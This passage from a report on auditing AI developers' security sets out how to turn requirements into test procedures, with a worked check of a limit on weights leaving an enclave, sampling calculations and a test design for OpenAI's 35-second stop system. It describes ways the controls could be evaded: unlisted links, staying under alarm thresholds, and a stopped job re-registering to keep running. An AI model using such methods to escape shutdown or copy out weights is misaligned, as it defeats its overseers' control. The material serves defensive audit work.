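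3. *Fix every open parameter.* The Code sets the strength of the encryption but not what makes a key's storage secure. It also names a TPM, although Amazon described keeping its keys in a central key management service. A literal test would fail Amazon for an arrangement that may be just as safe, so the new wording should allow for equivalents.
4. *State the attacker.* Encryption stops a burglar who steals a drive, but not an administrator who can also get the key. The choice of attacker can change a requirement without changing any safeguard. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer covered any sophisticated insiders. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state.
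5. *Replace words such as "appropriate".* Here the word allows exceptions, so the new text has to specify who can grant one and for how long.
6. *Record who chose each value.*

The result might read as follows:

> 1. The developer uses AES-256 to encrypt every stored copy of its unreleased models' weights, including checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and backups.
> 2. The developer uses AES-256 to encrypt the weights whenever they leave a server, whether over a network or on a drive.
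> 3. The developer keeps the keys in a TPM, or in a hardware module validated to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3, and nobody can export the keys in readable form.
> 4. No employee acting alone, including an administrator of the storage system, can decrypt the weights outside the memory of an approved server.
> 5. An exception to statements 1 to 4 is valid only if the head of security approved it in writing before it began, it lasts no more than seven days, and the developer has listed it for the auditor.

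The record of choices goes with it. (The choices here are invented, apart from the Code's own.)

| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| At least 256-bit security | The Code |
| Checkpoints and backups count as weights | The auditor, because a thief could use either |
| Encryption starts at the edge of the server | The auditor, who chose a looser boundary than the SL5 Standard, which also requires encryption between chips |
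| A hardware module can replace a TPM | The developer proposed it and the auditor accepted it, taking the FIPS level from the SL5 rule for network encryption |
| The attacker is an insider acting alone | The developer, in its Security Goal |
| Exceptions last seven days at most | The developer |

The table lets readers of the audit report see how much of the test the developer defined. A pass would deserve less confidence if the developer had chosen the attacker, the boundary and the exceptions.

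The rewritten text is also stricter than the original in places, and a developer could fairly object that it never agreed to a seven-day limit. The auditor and developer should therefore agree on the wording before the audit starts. If the developer then leaves an exception open for nine days, the auditor can report a failure against the agreed text without calling it a breach of the Code. Under the Code's rules of interpretation, signatories should read each measure in light of its purpose. That is a good argument for counting backups, but it doesn't set a number of days.

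### Requirements that nobody can test yet

Rewriting only works if somebody knows what success would look like. Thiergart and colleagues are candid about two requirements where nobody does.

To vet staff under the SL5 Standard, companies collect a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two tiers, they also interview the person and their references. But private companies can't search the government's records, and the task force doesn't know whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. It also hasn't settled how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring.

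An auditor can check that everyone in the top tier had their interviews and was rescreened within 13 months. It is much harder to check whether the process would catch a spy. A tester could apply for a job with a false history, but that would only show how the company handles one dishonest applicant. It would reveal little about whether the company would notice if a foreign service recruited an honest engineer three years into the job.

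The other requirement concerns poisoned data, which an attacker has altered so that a model trained on it misbehaves. Companies must examine all incoming data for such content and block it. But the standard describes the best available defences as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", so no company can meet this requirement as written. The EU Code requires only "checking training data for indications of tampering", which almost any company could do, even with a bad detector.

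Part of the SL5 requirement is testable. New data must wait in a separate staging area until it passes screening, so an auditor can try to move an unscreened file out of that area. The auditor can also plant known examples of poisoned data and count how many the detector finds. A high score would show only that the detector catches published attacks, and a capable attacker would presumably use a different one.

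In both cases the auditor should give a verdict on the parts that can be tested and write "not determined" beside the rest. Passing the whole requirement would falsely imply that the untested parts had been shown to be met. It would also be unfair to fail a company that had done everything anyone knows how to do.

### Box-ticking and ageing

The main objection to exact wording is that companies will satisfy the words and neglect the purpose. If the rule is that two people must approve each use of the weights, a company can comply by having the second person approve two hundred requests a day with little or no review, and nothing in the log would look wrong.

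Anthropic has described a version of this problem in its capability evaluations. Its policy once required an evaluation every three months. The company finished one round three days late and reported that the extra time had improved the work. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed evaluations. The specific interval was still useful, because without it nobody could have established that the company was late.

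Exact wording also goes out of date quickly. In the December 2025 comparison, Amazon's policy cited FIPS 140-2 for its key storage, while the SL5 Standard required the successor, FIPS 140-3. The experts who led drafting of the EU chapter recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A developer's own framework may instead change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so an auditor working from it has to write down which version the audit uses.

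The usual reply is to keep the goal fixed and let the tests change. The Code does this by keeping its objectives the same while letting companies substitute better measures. In the encryption example, the goal would be that nobody can read a stolen copy of the weights. AES-256, the FIPS level and the tests would go in a dated annex, and the auditor could replace them when a better method appeared or somebody broke the old one. To guard against box-ticking, the auditor could add new tests without notice, such as sending a plainly improper request to the colleague who approves everything.

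This deals well with ageing and partly with box-ticking. Somebody still has to judge whether a new test is as demanding as the old one, and a company with that power could retire any test it expected to fail. The auditor, or whoever wrote the standard, should therefore control the annex. Running the old and new tests together once would show whether the new one misses anything the old one caught.

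## Writing the procedure, with a worked example

Once an auditor and a developer have agreed on the wording of a requirement, someone has to write down how the auditor will check it. NIST and the payment card industry have each published hundreds of such instructions. Both sets are good models, but they leave a lot for the auditor to decide.

### NIST's form

NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, has a companion, SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022), which gives a procedure for assessing each control. NIST last updated the current revision, the fifth, in August 2025. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) uses the same form for the rules that defence contractors follow, and explains the parts of a procedure.

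Each procedure starts with an objective, which consists of the words "Determine if" and a list of determination statements. After that come three methods:

- To *examine* is to read, inspect or analyse something, such as a policy or a log.
- To *interview* is to discuss it with the people involved.
- To *test* is to make something operate under set conditions and compare what happens with what should happen.

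Each method has a list of objects to apply it to. These can be documents, safeguards built into hardware or software, activities such as making backups, or people.

Ross and Pillitteri's procedure for administrators' accounts is typical. In paraphrase, the auditor has to determine whether:

1. the organisation has defined which people or roles may have these accounts
2. only those people or roles have them
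3. the holders use ordinary accounts for work unrelated to security.

The auditor can choose from eight kinds of record to examine and three groups of people to interview. The only entry under "test" is "mechanisms for implementing least privilege functions". One auditor might log in as an ordinary user and try to change a firewall rule, while another might skip the test, because Ross and Pillitteri set no minimum number of methods or objects. They wanted a form flexible enough for many kinds of organisation, but a procedure for one control at one AI developer can be less flexible.

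The form also has the weakness of accepting any value the organisation chooses for a parameter. In the procedure above, the auditor first checks whether the organisation has defined who may have the accounts, and any definition will do. SC-7(10), the control on *exfiltration* (getting data out of a network without permission), has the same problem. According to ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10*, the auditor determines whether "the frequency for conducting exfiltration tests is defined", which a company could satisfy by deciding to test every ten years.

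Other bodies have set this frequency themselves. The Gouvernement du Québec's *SC-07(10) Prévention de l’exfiltration* (2026) sets it to once a year or after any significant change. Under a British defence requirement reproduced in myctrl.tools' *4105.0*, suppliers must test at least every 12 months, through both authorised and covert channels.

The auditor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". "Other than satisfied" covers both a control that failed and one the auditor couldn't get enough information about. A developer that refused to hand over its logs would receive the same mark as one whose logs showed a theft. A better procedure records "not determined" as a separate result.

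### Depth and coverage

Under NIST's form, an assessment can be more or less thorough in two ways. *Depth* is how closely the auditor looks at each thing, and *coverage* is how many things the auditor looks at. Both have three levels, which NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* describes like this:

| Level | Depth, for documents | Depth, for activities and devices | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Review: look for the required content and obvious errors | Observe: watch whether it appears to work as intended | A representative sample |
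| Focused | Study: read in more depth | Inspect: watch and actively investigate | The same, plus specific items that matter to the objective |
| Comprehensive | Analyse: read closely enough to judge whether the document is correct, complete and consistent | Analyse: investigate thoroughly and in detail | A larger sample still |

The levels are useful for agreeing on a budget, but they don't specify what the auditor does. NIST describes a focused test as a basic one with "more in-depth testing" added, which is too vague for an auditor to follow. The writer of a procedure should choose a level and then specify the extra work it requires. For a firewall, a basic test could consist of reading its rules, and a focused test could add sending traffic that the rules forbid.

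### What the assessment cases added

Some organisations liked the flexibility of NIST's form, while others wanted to know exactly which steps to take. In October 2007 NIST started a project for the second group, with the Justice Department leading several other agencies. They wrote an *assessment case* for each control, a worked example of how an auditor might assess it.

Ross, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Guide for Assessing the Security Controls in Federal Information Systems*, printed the case for AC-3, a control on enforcing access rules. It has two determination statements for the basic control: that the system enforces people's authorisations, and that their privileges on the system match the documents. The auditor reaches a verdict in four steps:

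1. Read the policy and design documents to find out which mechanisms should enforce the rules.
2. Inspect a sample of those mechanisms to see whether the organisation uses them.
3. Compare the settings of the same sample with the documented authorisations.
4. Test the same sample.

Each step builds on the one before. By the time the auditor tests a mechanism, they know that it should exist, that it exists, and whom it should keep out. The case also lists 13 other controls to assess first, such as account management. An auditor would struggle to test whether a system blocks unauthorised people without knowing who is authorised.

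The step numbers are useful too, because each one includes the number of the determination statement it supports. A reader can use them to find a mistake in the same case. One part covers industrial equipment on which certain actions need two people's approval. Its two determination statements cover whether the organisation has defined those actions and whether it has procedures for approving them. But three of the five steps carry the number of a third statement, which doesn't exist. An auditor could therefore test the two-person rule, find that it fails, and have no statement to mark as not true.

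Even the assessment cases are not executable procedures. The test in step 4 consists of "conducting generalized testing", and only moderate- or high-impact systems need it. NIST expects auditors to write more detailed test scripts for particular equipment where needed.

The cases match a version of the catalogue that is two revisions old. The group that wrote them has disbanded, and NIST will not write cases for newer versions, though it suggests using the old ones as models.

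### The payment card layout

The card industry prints each requirement beside the instructions for testing it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, applies to companies that store, process or transmit card data. Its closest match to SC-7(10) is requirement 1.3.2, on traffic leaving the part of the network that handles card data. WithPCI's *1.3.2 Outbound traffic from the CDE is restricted* reproduces the requirement and its tests, and G5 Cybersecurity's *PCI DSS Requirement* adds the objective. In paraphrase:

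| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement 1.3.2 | Only necessary traffic may leave, and the company specifically denies all other traffic |
| Test 1.3.2.a | Examine the company's configuration standards to verify that they define this restriction |
| Test 1.3.2.b | Examine the configurations of the network devices to verify that they apply it |
| Objective | Unauthorised traffic cannot leave |

With this layout, the company can read the test months in advance and run it on itself, and anyone drafting the standard would notice a requirement with no test beside it. Splitting the test in two also helps, because a company whose rule exists only on paper will pass 1.3.2.a and fail 1.3.2.b.

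But an assessor could complete both tests without sending any data across the boundary. The PCI Security Standards Council has three assessment methods, examine, observe and interview, and none involves attacking or overloading anything. For some controls, the assessor reviews a test that someone else ran. Under requirement 11.4.5, which covers keeping card systems separate from the rest of the network, the assessor reads the results of the latest simulated attack and checks that the tester was qualified and independent. According to WithPCI's copy of the rule, the tester can be a company employee. That may be enough for a retailer, but an auditor checking a defence against a foreign intelligence service should try to get data out.

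PCI DSS sets parameters more precisely than NIST's form does. "Daily" includes weekends, and "quarterly" means at least once every 90 to 92 days. Its definition of "promptly" is less precise: "as soon as reasonably possible". A company that misses a scheduled check can still pass if it noticed the lapse through its own process, found the cause and did the check as soon as possible. However, a control scheduled for a future date doesn't count as in place.

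A company can also meet most objectives in its own way, which the Council calls the *customized approach*. The assessor then has to write new tests for the company's method. AI developers will need this approach for many of their safeguards, since nobody has yet published a standard test for safeguards such as weight enclaves.

### The fields of a complete procedure

An executable procedure needs everything in the table below. The last column compares it with the layouts of NIST's assessment cases and PCI DSS.

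| Field | What goes in it | In the existing layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The agreed wording, its source and its version | Both |
| Attacker | Whom the control should stop, and what they already control | Neither |
| Parameters | Every open value, and who chose it | PCI DSS fixes many; NIST leaves them to the organisation |
| Preconditions | What the auditor needs before starting | The cases list controls to assess first |
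| Determination statements | One claim each, which can be true or not true | The cases; PCI DSS often puts several claims in one test |
| Action steps | A method, an object and an action for every statement | Both, often in general terms |
| Sample | How many items, and who picks them | Both, without exact numbers |
| Pass rule | The result that makes each statement true, and any result that makes the test invalid | Both rely on the auditor to "verify" |
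| Evidence | What to keep, and where | Separate report forms |
| Safe stopping | When to stop, who decides, and how to put everything back | Neither |
| Limits | What a pass does not establish | Neither |

Stopping a test safely matters more at an AI developer than in most audits because the test runs on live systems, and a careless test could interrupt a training run costing millions of dollars. It could also create the kind of vulnerability it was meant to find, if someone weakens a safeguard for the test and forgets to restore it.

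A procedure can have a fixed pass rule and still heed the warning from Ross and colleagues that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass-fail results, or generating paperwork". An auditor who only follows steps will miss anything the writer didn't think of, so the auditor should treat the steps as a minimum and be free to add more. The auditor shouldn't drop a step, or change the pass rule after seeing the result.

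### A limit on data leaving the enclave

SC-7(10) requires the organisation to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses. The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) adds that hardware must limit how fast data can leave a weight enclave. Weights are enormous and the useful results of running a model are small, so a low enough limit lets the results through but makes copying out the weights take too long. The limit is supposed to work even if nobody notices the theft.

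They don't give a number. The developer has to choose a limit that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", given the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The calculation is simple:

copying time = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ total outgoing limit

(A model's parameters are the individual numbers that make up its weights, and have nothing to do with the parameters of a procedure.)

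An illustrative model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 Mbit/s, which is a million bits per second, sending a full copy would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. But a thief can compress the model first, often with only a modest loss of quality. At four bits per parameter, sending it would take about 46 days.

| Stored form | Outgoing links, each limited to 1 Mbit/s | Time to copy |
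|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes per parameter | 1 | 185 days |
| 4 bits per parameter | 1 | 46 days |
| 2 bytes per parameter | 10 | 18.5 days |
| 4 bits per parameter | 10 | 4.6 days |

A developer could therefore write "185 days" in its security plan, install ten correctly limited links, and lose the model in under a week, so the limit in the procedure has to apply to all links combined.

For theft of the compressed copy to take a year, the developer would need a total limit of about 127 kbit/s. That would be tight, since even 1 Mbit/s carries only around 30,000 tokens of plain text a second, and a developer running thousands of AI agents might want more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways of sending less, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

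### The procedure in full

All figures here are illustrative. The procedure covers only the limit itself. To check the other half of SC-7(10), the auditor would compare the dates of the developer's own exfiltration tests with the frequency the developer promised.

*Requirement.* Hardware limits the data leaving the weight enclave over all networks to a total of 1 Mbit/s.

*Attacker.* Someone who has administrator rights on every server in the enclave but cannot touch the device that enforces the limit.

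*Parameters.*

| Parameter | Value | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Models to protect | Every model on the developer's SL5 list; the smallest has one trillion parameters | Developer |
| Smallest usable form | 4 bits per parameter | Auditor |
| Shortest acceptable copying time | 40 days | Developer |
| Total outgoing limit | 1 Mbit/s | Developer |
| Length of the transfer test | 24 hours | Auditor |
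| Time allowed for staff to acknowledge an alarm | 15 minutes | Developer |

*Preconditions.*

- The auditor has the list of models, the network drawings, and a log of every change to the limiting device since the last audit.
- An administrator has filled a server in the enclave with random dummy data. No test uses real weights.
- The auditor has a receiving machine on the developer's internal network, just outside the enclave.
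- The head of operations knows the test dates and has named someone who can stop a test at any hour. The staff who watch for alarms don't know the dates.

*Statement 1: the developer set the limit low enough for its smallest protected model.*

1. Examine the developer's calculation and the date on it.
2. Repeat the calculation for each model on the list, at 4 bits per parameter, using the combined limit of all outgoing links.

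The developer passes if every result is at least 40 days and it has redone its own calculation since it last added a model or a link.

*Statement 2: every network path out of the enclave goes through a limiting device.*

1. Examine the drawings and list every outgoing path.
2. Walk around the enclave and trace every cable that leaves it, including those for equipment management, cooling and building alarms. Look for radio transmitters as well.
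3. During a maintenance hour, have an administrator unplug every path on the list. Then try to reach the receiving machine, and any other outside address, from ten servers of the auditor's choice and from one management port on each type of equipment.

Pass: the walk turns up nothing missing from the list, and no data gets out while the listed paths are unplugged.

*Statement 3: no more than 1 Mbit/s can leave in practice.*

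1. Watch an administrator send the dummy data between two servers inside the enclave at 100 Mbit/s or more.
2. Attach a counter to the outer side of the limiting device on every link.
3. Have the administrator send dummy data from several servers at once, over all the links, for 24 hours.
4. Add up the counters, including any ordinary traffic.
5. Export the device's record of how much data left on each day since the last audit.

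The result is "pass" if the counters total between 10 GB and 10.8 GB and no earlier day's total is higher. The upper limit is what 1 Mbit/s can carry in 24 hours. If the counters total less than 10 GB, the result is "not determined".

*Statement 4: nobody can raise the limit alone, or from inside the enclave.*

1. Examine the list of people who can log in to the limiting device or open its cabinet.
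2. Interview two of them separately about how they would raise the limit in an emergency.
3. Ask one of them to try to raise it to 2 Mbit/s without a colleague's approval. Then have an administrator try from a server in the enclave.
4. If an interview reveals another method, try that too.
5. Compare every change in the log with its approvals.

Pass: all the attempts fail, and two different people approved every logged change before it took effect.

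*Statement 5: staff notice when someone tests or tampers with the limit.*

1. Trigger each of three alarms three times, on dates the monitoring staff don't know. The alarms are for an outgoing link that has been more than 90 per cent full for an hour, a failed attempt to change the limit, and a disconnected limiting device.
2. Record when a member of staff acknowledges each one.

Pass: staff acknowledge all nine alarms within 15 minutes.

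*Verdict.* The control passes if all five statements are true and fails if any is false. If none is false but at least one is "not determined", the verdict is "not determined".

*Evidence.* The auditor keeps the recalculation, dated photographs of the cables, the counter readings, the exported settings and logs, the interview notes and the alarm times. The network drawings stay in a sealed file at the developer's site because they would show a thief how the network is laid out.

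*Safe stopping.* The test stops if a real file reaches the receiving machine, if the transfer delays traffic that operations staff consider urgent, or if a real security incident begins. The auditor, the head of operations and the person on call can each order a stop. Afterwards, two people reconnect the cables, confirm that the settings match the copy exported before the test, and delete the dummy data. The auditor records any failure already seen and marks any statement the test did not finish checking as "not determined".

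*Limits.* A pass covers network traffic only, for the listed models, on the equipment installed at the time.

### Why the steps look like this

Some of these steps catch a bad test. If the administrator's servers were too slow to fill the link, the counters would show a small number and the limit would appear to work. The trial run inside the enclave and the 10 GB minimum guard against that. The dummy data is random so that the network equipment can't compress it. If the equipment compressed a file full of zeros before sending it, the link would never fill.

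The repeated alarm tests follow *Critical Control 17*, an older industry control on data leaks, in which testers move harmless data across the boundary and run each test at least three times. Three successes out of three are still weak evidence that an alarm always works.

The most questionable number is the 40 days. It suits the round figure of 1 Mbit/s, but an SL5 attacker can work for years, and the weights might still be worth stealing after 46 days. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit to hold even if detection fails, so a developer shouldn't defend 40 days by arguing that it would notice a steady leak well before then. For a real SL5 audit, the copying time should be at least as long as the weights remain valuable, and someone other than the developer should choose it.

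### How the procedure can pass while the weights leave

An *unlisted path* is the most obvious danger. The auditor traces the cables on only one day of the year. If a technician plugs in a temporary link the next week to update the cooling system and leaves it there, the procedure won't detect it until the next audit. A 1 Gbit/s link with no rate limit could transfer all 2 TB in under four and a half hours. The developer can reduce this risk by locking unused ports and setting an alarm for any new connection, and the auditor can test these controls by returning unannounced and plugging in a device.

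*A smaller model* can also be worth stealing. The developer decides which models go on the SL5 list, and may leave off a compact version trained to imitate the large one. If that version has 100 billion parameters and the thief stores each in four bits, copying it out at the permitted speed will take under five days. The auditor would never calculate this, because the model isn't on the list. The procedure could add a step in which the auditor searches the enclave for every file large enough to be a model and asks why each one is or isn't protected.

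The limit protects source code even less. A hundred megabytes of training code would get through in about 13 minutes, so code needs other controls.

*Removable media* bypass the limit. Thiergart and colleagues require transfers that exceed the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, so a developer that moves weights between enclaves will have drives leaving the building legitimately, and a 2 TB drive fits in a pocket. Removable media therefore need their own procedure, in which the auditor compares the drives that left with the approvals, checks who holds the decryption keys, and tries to carry a blank drive past the guards.

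The alarm goes off when a link is more than 90 per cent full for an hour, so a patient thief could also avoid it by keeping total traffic on the link to 80 per cent. If nobody else were using the link, the compressed copy would take 58 days instead of 46. Lowering the threshold would catch the thief but might also set off the alarm every busy afternoon, and staff soon learn to ignore frequent alarms. A weekly comparison of the data that left with the results people asked for would probably work better.

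Finally, there is *a limit that nobody recalculates*. The developer might pass in January and add nine more links in February, each with its own correctly set device. Until the next audit, an attacker using all the links at once could copy the full model in 18.5 days, or the compressed one in less than five. The procedure's four-bit figure can also become outdated. If researchers found a way to store a usable model at two bits per parameter, the copying time over the original link would fall to 23 days, but an auditor still using four bits would calculate 46 and pass the developer. The developer should repeat the calculation before approving any new link or protected model, and the auditor should review the four-bit figure before every audit.

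## Deciding how much to check and how often

An auditor with a finished procedure must still decide how many accounts, machines or log entries to check. NIST defines coverage levels but gives no numbers for them. The right number depends on how many failures the auditor is willing to miss, which for some security controls is none.

### Getting a complete list

A *population* is the full set of items that a determination statement covers. Its definition must specify a kind of item, a boundary, and start and end dates, as in "every account, human or machine, that could read any stored copy of the weights between 1 January and 31 December".

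A loose definition can exclude the most worrying items. A pilot-era edition of FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* gave the example "all employees with privileged access that are members of the Admin group". That leaves out contractors, machine accounts, and employees who have the same privileges but aren't in the group.

The auditor then has to find out whether the list is complete, by comparing it with a source that the people who keep the list don't control:

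| Population | Usual source of the list | Something to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The system that grants access | Accounts that appear in the storage system's read logs |
| Machines | The developer's inventory | Network scans, purchase invoices and a walk through the building |
| Access grants | The approval system | Permission changes recorded by the storage system |
| Changes | The change-approval log | Differences between copies of the settings saved a week apart |

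An auditor who picks machines from the inventory and finds them in the racks has confirmed only that those machines exist. To discover unlisted machines, the auditor has to start in the racks and look each one up in the inventory.

Two imperfect lists can also give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose the access system lists 380 accounts, the read logs show 300, and 285 appear in both. The 15 logged accounts missing from the access system are already audit findings. The access system contains 95 per cent of the accounts in the logs (285 of 300). If it also contains 95 per cent of all accounts, the total is 380 ÷ 0.95 = 400. The two lists together name 395, so about five accounts are probably on neither. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, but an intruder who hid an account from one list probably hid it from the other too, so five is likely to be an underestimate.

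### The zero-failure sample

Suppose a fraction *p* of the items in a large population fail. An item picked at random passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* items all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants a clean sample to be unlikely if the failure rate is as bad as *p*. For 95 per cent confidence, that probability should be no more than 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 1 − confidence and taking logarithms gives:

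n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − tolerated failure rate)

To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of items fail, the auditor needs 59 checks without a failure, since ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4.

| Tolerated failure rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

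Dividing three by the tolerated failure rate gives about the number of checks, all clean, needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that the actual rate is lower. Twenty clean checks show only that the failure rate is probably below 14 per cent. Likewise, planting 20 accounts and finding them all on a list shows only that the list probably misses fewer than 14 per cent of such accounts.

The calculation assumes that the auditor picks the items at random and that a check never misses a failure. If each check catches only four failures in five, the auditor must check 74 items instead of 59.

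Fairly good companies will also often fail under this rule. A developer whose real failure rate is 1 per cent, well inside a 5 per cent tolerance, would have at least one failure in a sample of 59 about 45 per cent of the time. The auditor could instead check 93 items and allow one failure, which gives the same confidence and would fail that developer about 24 per cent of the time. But the auditor has to choose between these plans before starting. If they plan on 59, find one failure and then extend the sample to 93, their real confidence drops to about 92.5 per cent.

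### One bad account among 400

A 5 per cent tolerance might be fine for late training certificates. If 400 accounts can read the weights, the same tolerance means accepting that almost 20 of them might have access they shouldn't, and a thief needs only one account to steal the weights.

If exactly one of the 400 accounts is bad, a random sample of *n* accounts includes it with probability *n* ÷ 400. The standard sample of 59 would miss it 85 per cent of the time. To find it with 95 per cent probability, the auditor has to check 380 accounts, and might as well check all 400. Even with five bad accounts, finding at least one with the same probability takes 180 checks. Starting with the riskiest accounts, as nuclear inspectors do with equipment, helps only if the bad one looks risky.

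When a computer can read the answer for each item, the auditor should use a script to check every item. A script can compare 400 accounts with the approved register, or every leaver's last day with the date their access ended, about as easily as it can compare 59 of them.

Sampling still makes sense where a person has to judge each item, for example to decide whether a written reason for access was good. The auditor could read the reasons for every grant that allowed copying and for a random 59 of the rest. Sampling also suits events that the auditor has to create, because there is no complete list of them to check.

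### Testing OpenAI's 35-second stop

OpenAI made a claim in November 2026 that needs that kind of test. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. Each research job has an identifier, and the *inference engine* (the software that runs the model) checks with Control Room that the job is still authorised before producing output. A stop order cancels the authorisation. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent results under different operating conditions.

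The auditor first has to decide when timing starts. OpenAI's summary counts from "a decision to intervene", but its more exact definition, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, counts from when Control Room receives the order. If the order takes a minute to arrive, OpenAI could meet the time limit under the second definition but miss it under the first. The auditor should base the verdict on the exact definition and also report the time measured from the decision. Timing ends with the last piece of output that any engine produces for the job.

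OpenAI says a stop takes at most 35 seconds. Trials can't prove this, though a single 36-second stop would disprove it. If 299 trials all finish in time, the auditor can report with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of stops under those conditions run late.

The timing of the stop orders matters as much as their number. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) attributes the delay to a cache, which presumably lets an engine reuse a recent authorisation for a short time. The slowest stop would then be one ordered just after an engine had renewed its authorisation. Random timing would seldom produce that case, so the auditor should add trials that aim for it.

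Here is one possible design:

| Condition | Trials | Notice to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, at random times over four weeks | 299 | None |
| Order sent just after an engine renews its authorisation | 59 | None |
| Busiest hours | 59 | None |
| One job using several models on many engines | 59 | None |
| One very long answer already under way | 59 | None |
| 200 test jobs stopped at once | 59 | Head of operations only |
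| Engines cut off from Control Room | 5 | Full |

The auditor should report each row separately, because 299 quick stops on quiet afternoons could hide problems at the busiest hours. The trials also need to be spread out over time, because 59 stops in the same minute would mostly measure performance during that minute.

Surprise helps in these trials even though the stop is automatic once the order arrives and nobody has to react. Engineers who knew the date could add spare capacity or make the cache expire sooner. The cut-off trials are an exception, because OpenAI designed the engines to refuse all requests if Control Room becomes unavailable, and a successful test on the whole system would therefore halt its research. Five announced trials on an isolated group of engines would show whether they refuse requests as designed, but not how reliably.

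For each trial, the auditor starts two identical harmless jobs that generate text continuously, then orders one to stop. If both stop, the trial is invalid, because an ordinary fault may have ended them. The stop times should come from the engines' output records, synchronized to the same clock as the order, not from Control Room's note that it ended the job.

The auditor should keep watching for another ten minutes because, according to CIOL, the program behind a job may keep running after losing its authorisation. If that program can register as a new job and continue, the model has been interrupted only briefly.

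The trials also depend on a complete list of engines. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that OpenAI continually sweeps its systems for improper launches. An auditor could test those sweeps by starting a harmless engine that never consults Control Room and recording how long it runs before it is stopped.

Deciding to stop a job can take far longer than stopping it. Diario TI reports that in a September incident, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand. In August, OpenAI had given staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert was false; if they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. The time from the alert to the order to stop therefore needs its own determination statement, with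 trials that the reviewers don't know about.

### On a date, over a period, or all the time

A *point-in-time* audit describes the company on one date. It suits things that rarely change, such as the thickness of a wall, and new controls that have no history yet. An audit *over a period* draws its evidence from, say, the past 12 months, so it can establish operating effectiveness. In *continuous* auditing, software repeats the checks every few days or hours.

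Suppose a fault leaves the weights readable by all staff for ten days of the year. An auditor who checks one random day has a 2.7 per cent chance of seeing it, while one who examines the saved settings for 59 random days has about an 83 per cent chance. A weekly check that works is certain to catch it.

A weekly check would probably miss an insider who opened access for two hours, especially if the insider knew the schedule. Even a check at a random moment each week would have only about a 1 per cent chance of catching it. To catch brief openings, the auditor needs a log of every change, kept where the people making the changes can't edit it.

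### FedRAMP 20x

The US government has been rebuilding FedRAMP, its approval programme for cloud services, around frequent automated checks. The programme has an older path, Rev5, which uses NIST's controls and long written plans, and a new one, 20x. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a field report by a participant in the 20x pilot, describes the old approach as struggling to keep pace with cloud software. 20x replaces the controls with *Key Security Indicators*, short statements of what should be true of a secure service. FedRAMP cut these from 60 to 46 before the launch, but its *Changelog* (2026) says that more than 150 other rules also apply.

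FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires 20x providers to check their machines at least every seven days in Class B and every three days in the stricter Class C. They must check everything else, such as staff procedures, every three months. If the checking process breaks down, they must treat that as a vulnerability. This is a good rule for AI developers to copy, because a checker that has stopped working reports no problems even when there are some.

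Providers run these checks on themselves, and an outside assessor usually comes once a year. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires the assessor to establish that each measure exists and works, for which documents and screenshots are not enough. The pilot rules, in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, also explicitly required assessors to check whether the automated checks covered every resource on the provider's list. Auditors of AI developers should keep that step.

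The second phase of the pilot ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions, according to FedRAMP (2026). The programme authorised a first cohort of up to three services on 6 March and six more providers by 27 April. Reviews went faster when providers had defined what would count as a failure and when assessors had read the code behind the checks. However, assessors were unsure how deeply and widely to test. These are FedRAMP's conclusions about its own pilot, and they concern how the reviews went, not whether the checks caught more weaknesses than the old method.

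The new path left the pilot stage in June 2026. According to GRC Report's *Proof Over Paperwork*, the new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, FedRAMP stops taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, and existing Rev5 authorisations should end by the close of 2028.

An AI developer could not adopt the current edition of FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) as it stands. One indicator requires providers to keep reviewing whether machines are "appropriately configured to limit inbound and outbound network traffic". A developer could run that check every three days and pass with an outbound limit high enough for an attacker to copy out a model overnight.

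### OSCAL

Automated checks are easier to audit if every company records the results in the same way. The Open Security Control Assessment Language (OSCAL), which NIST began developing with FedRAMP in 2018, is a set of standard file formats for controls, security plans and assessment results. An auditor's software could use these files to link each result to its requirement and list what has changed since the previous week.

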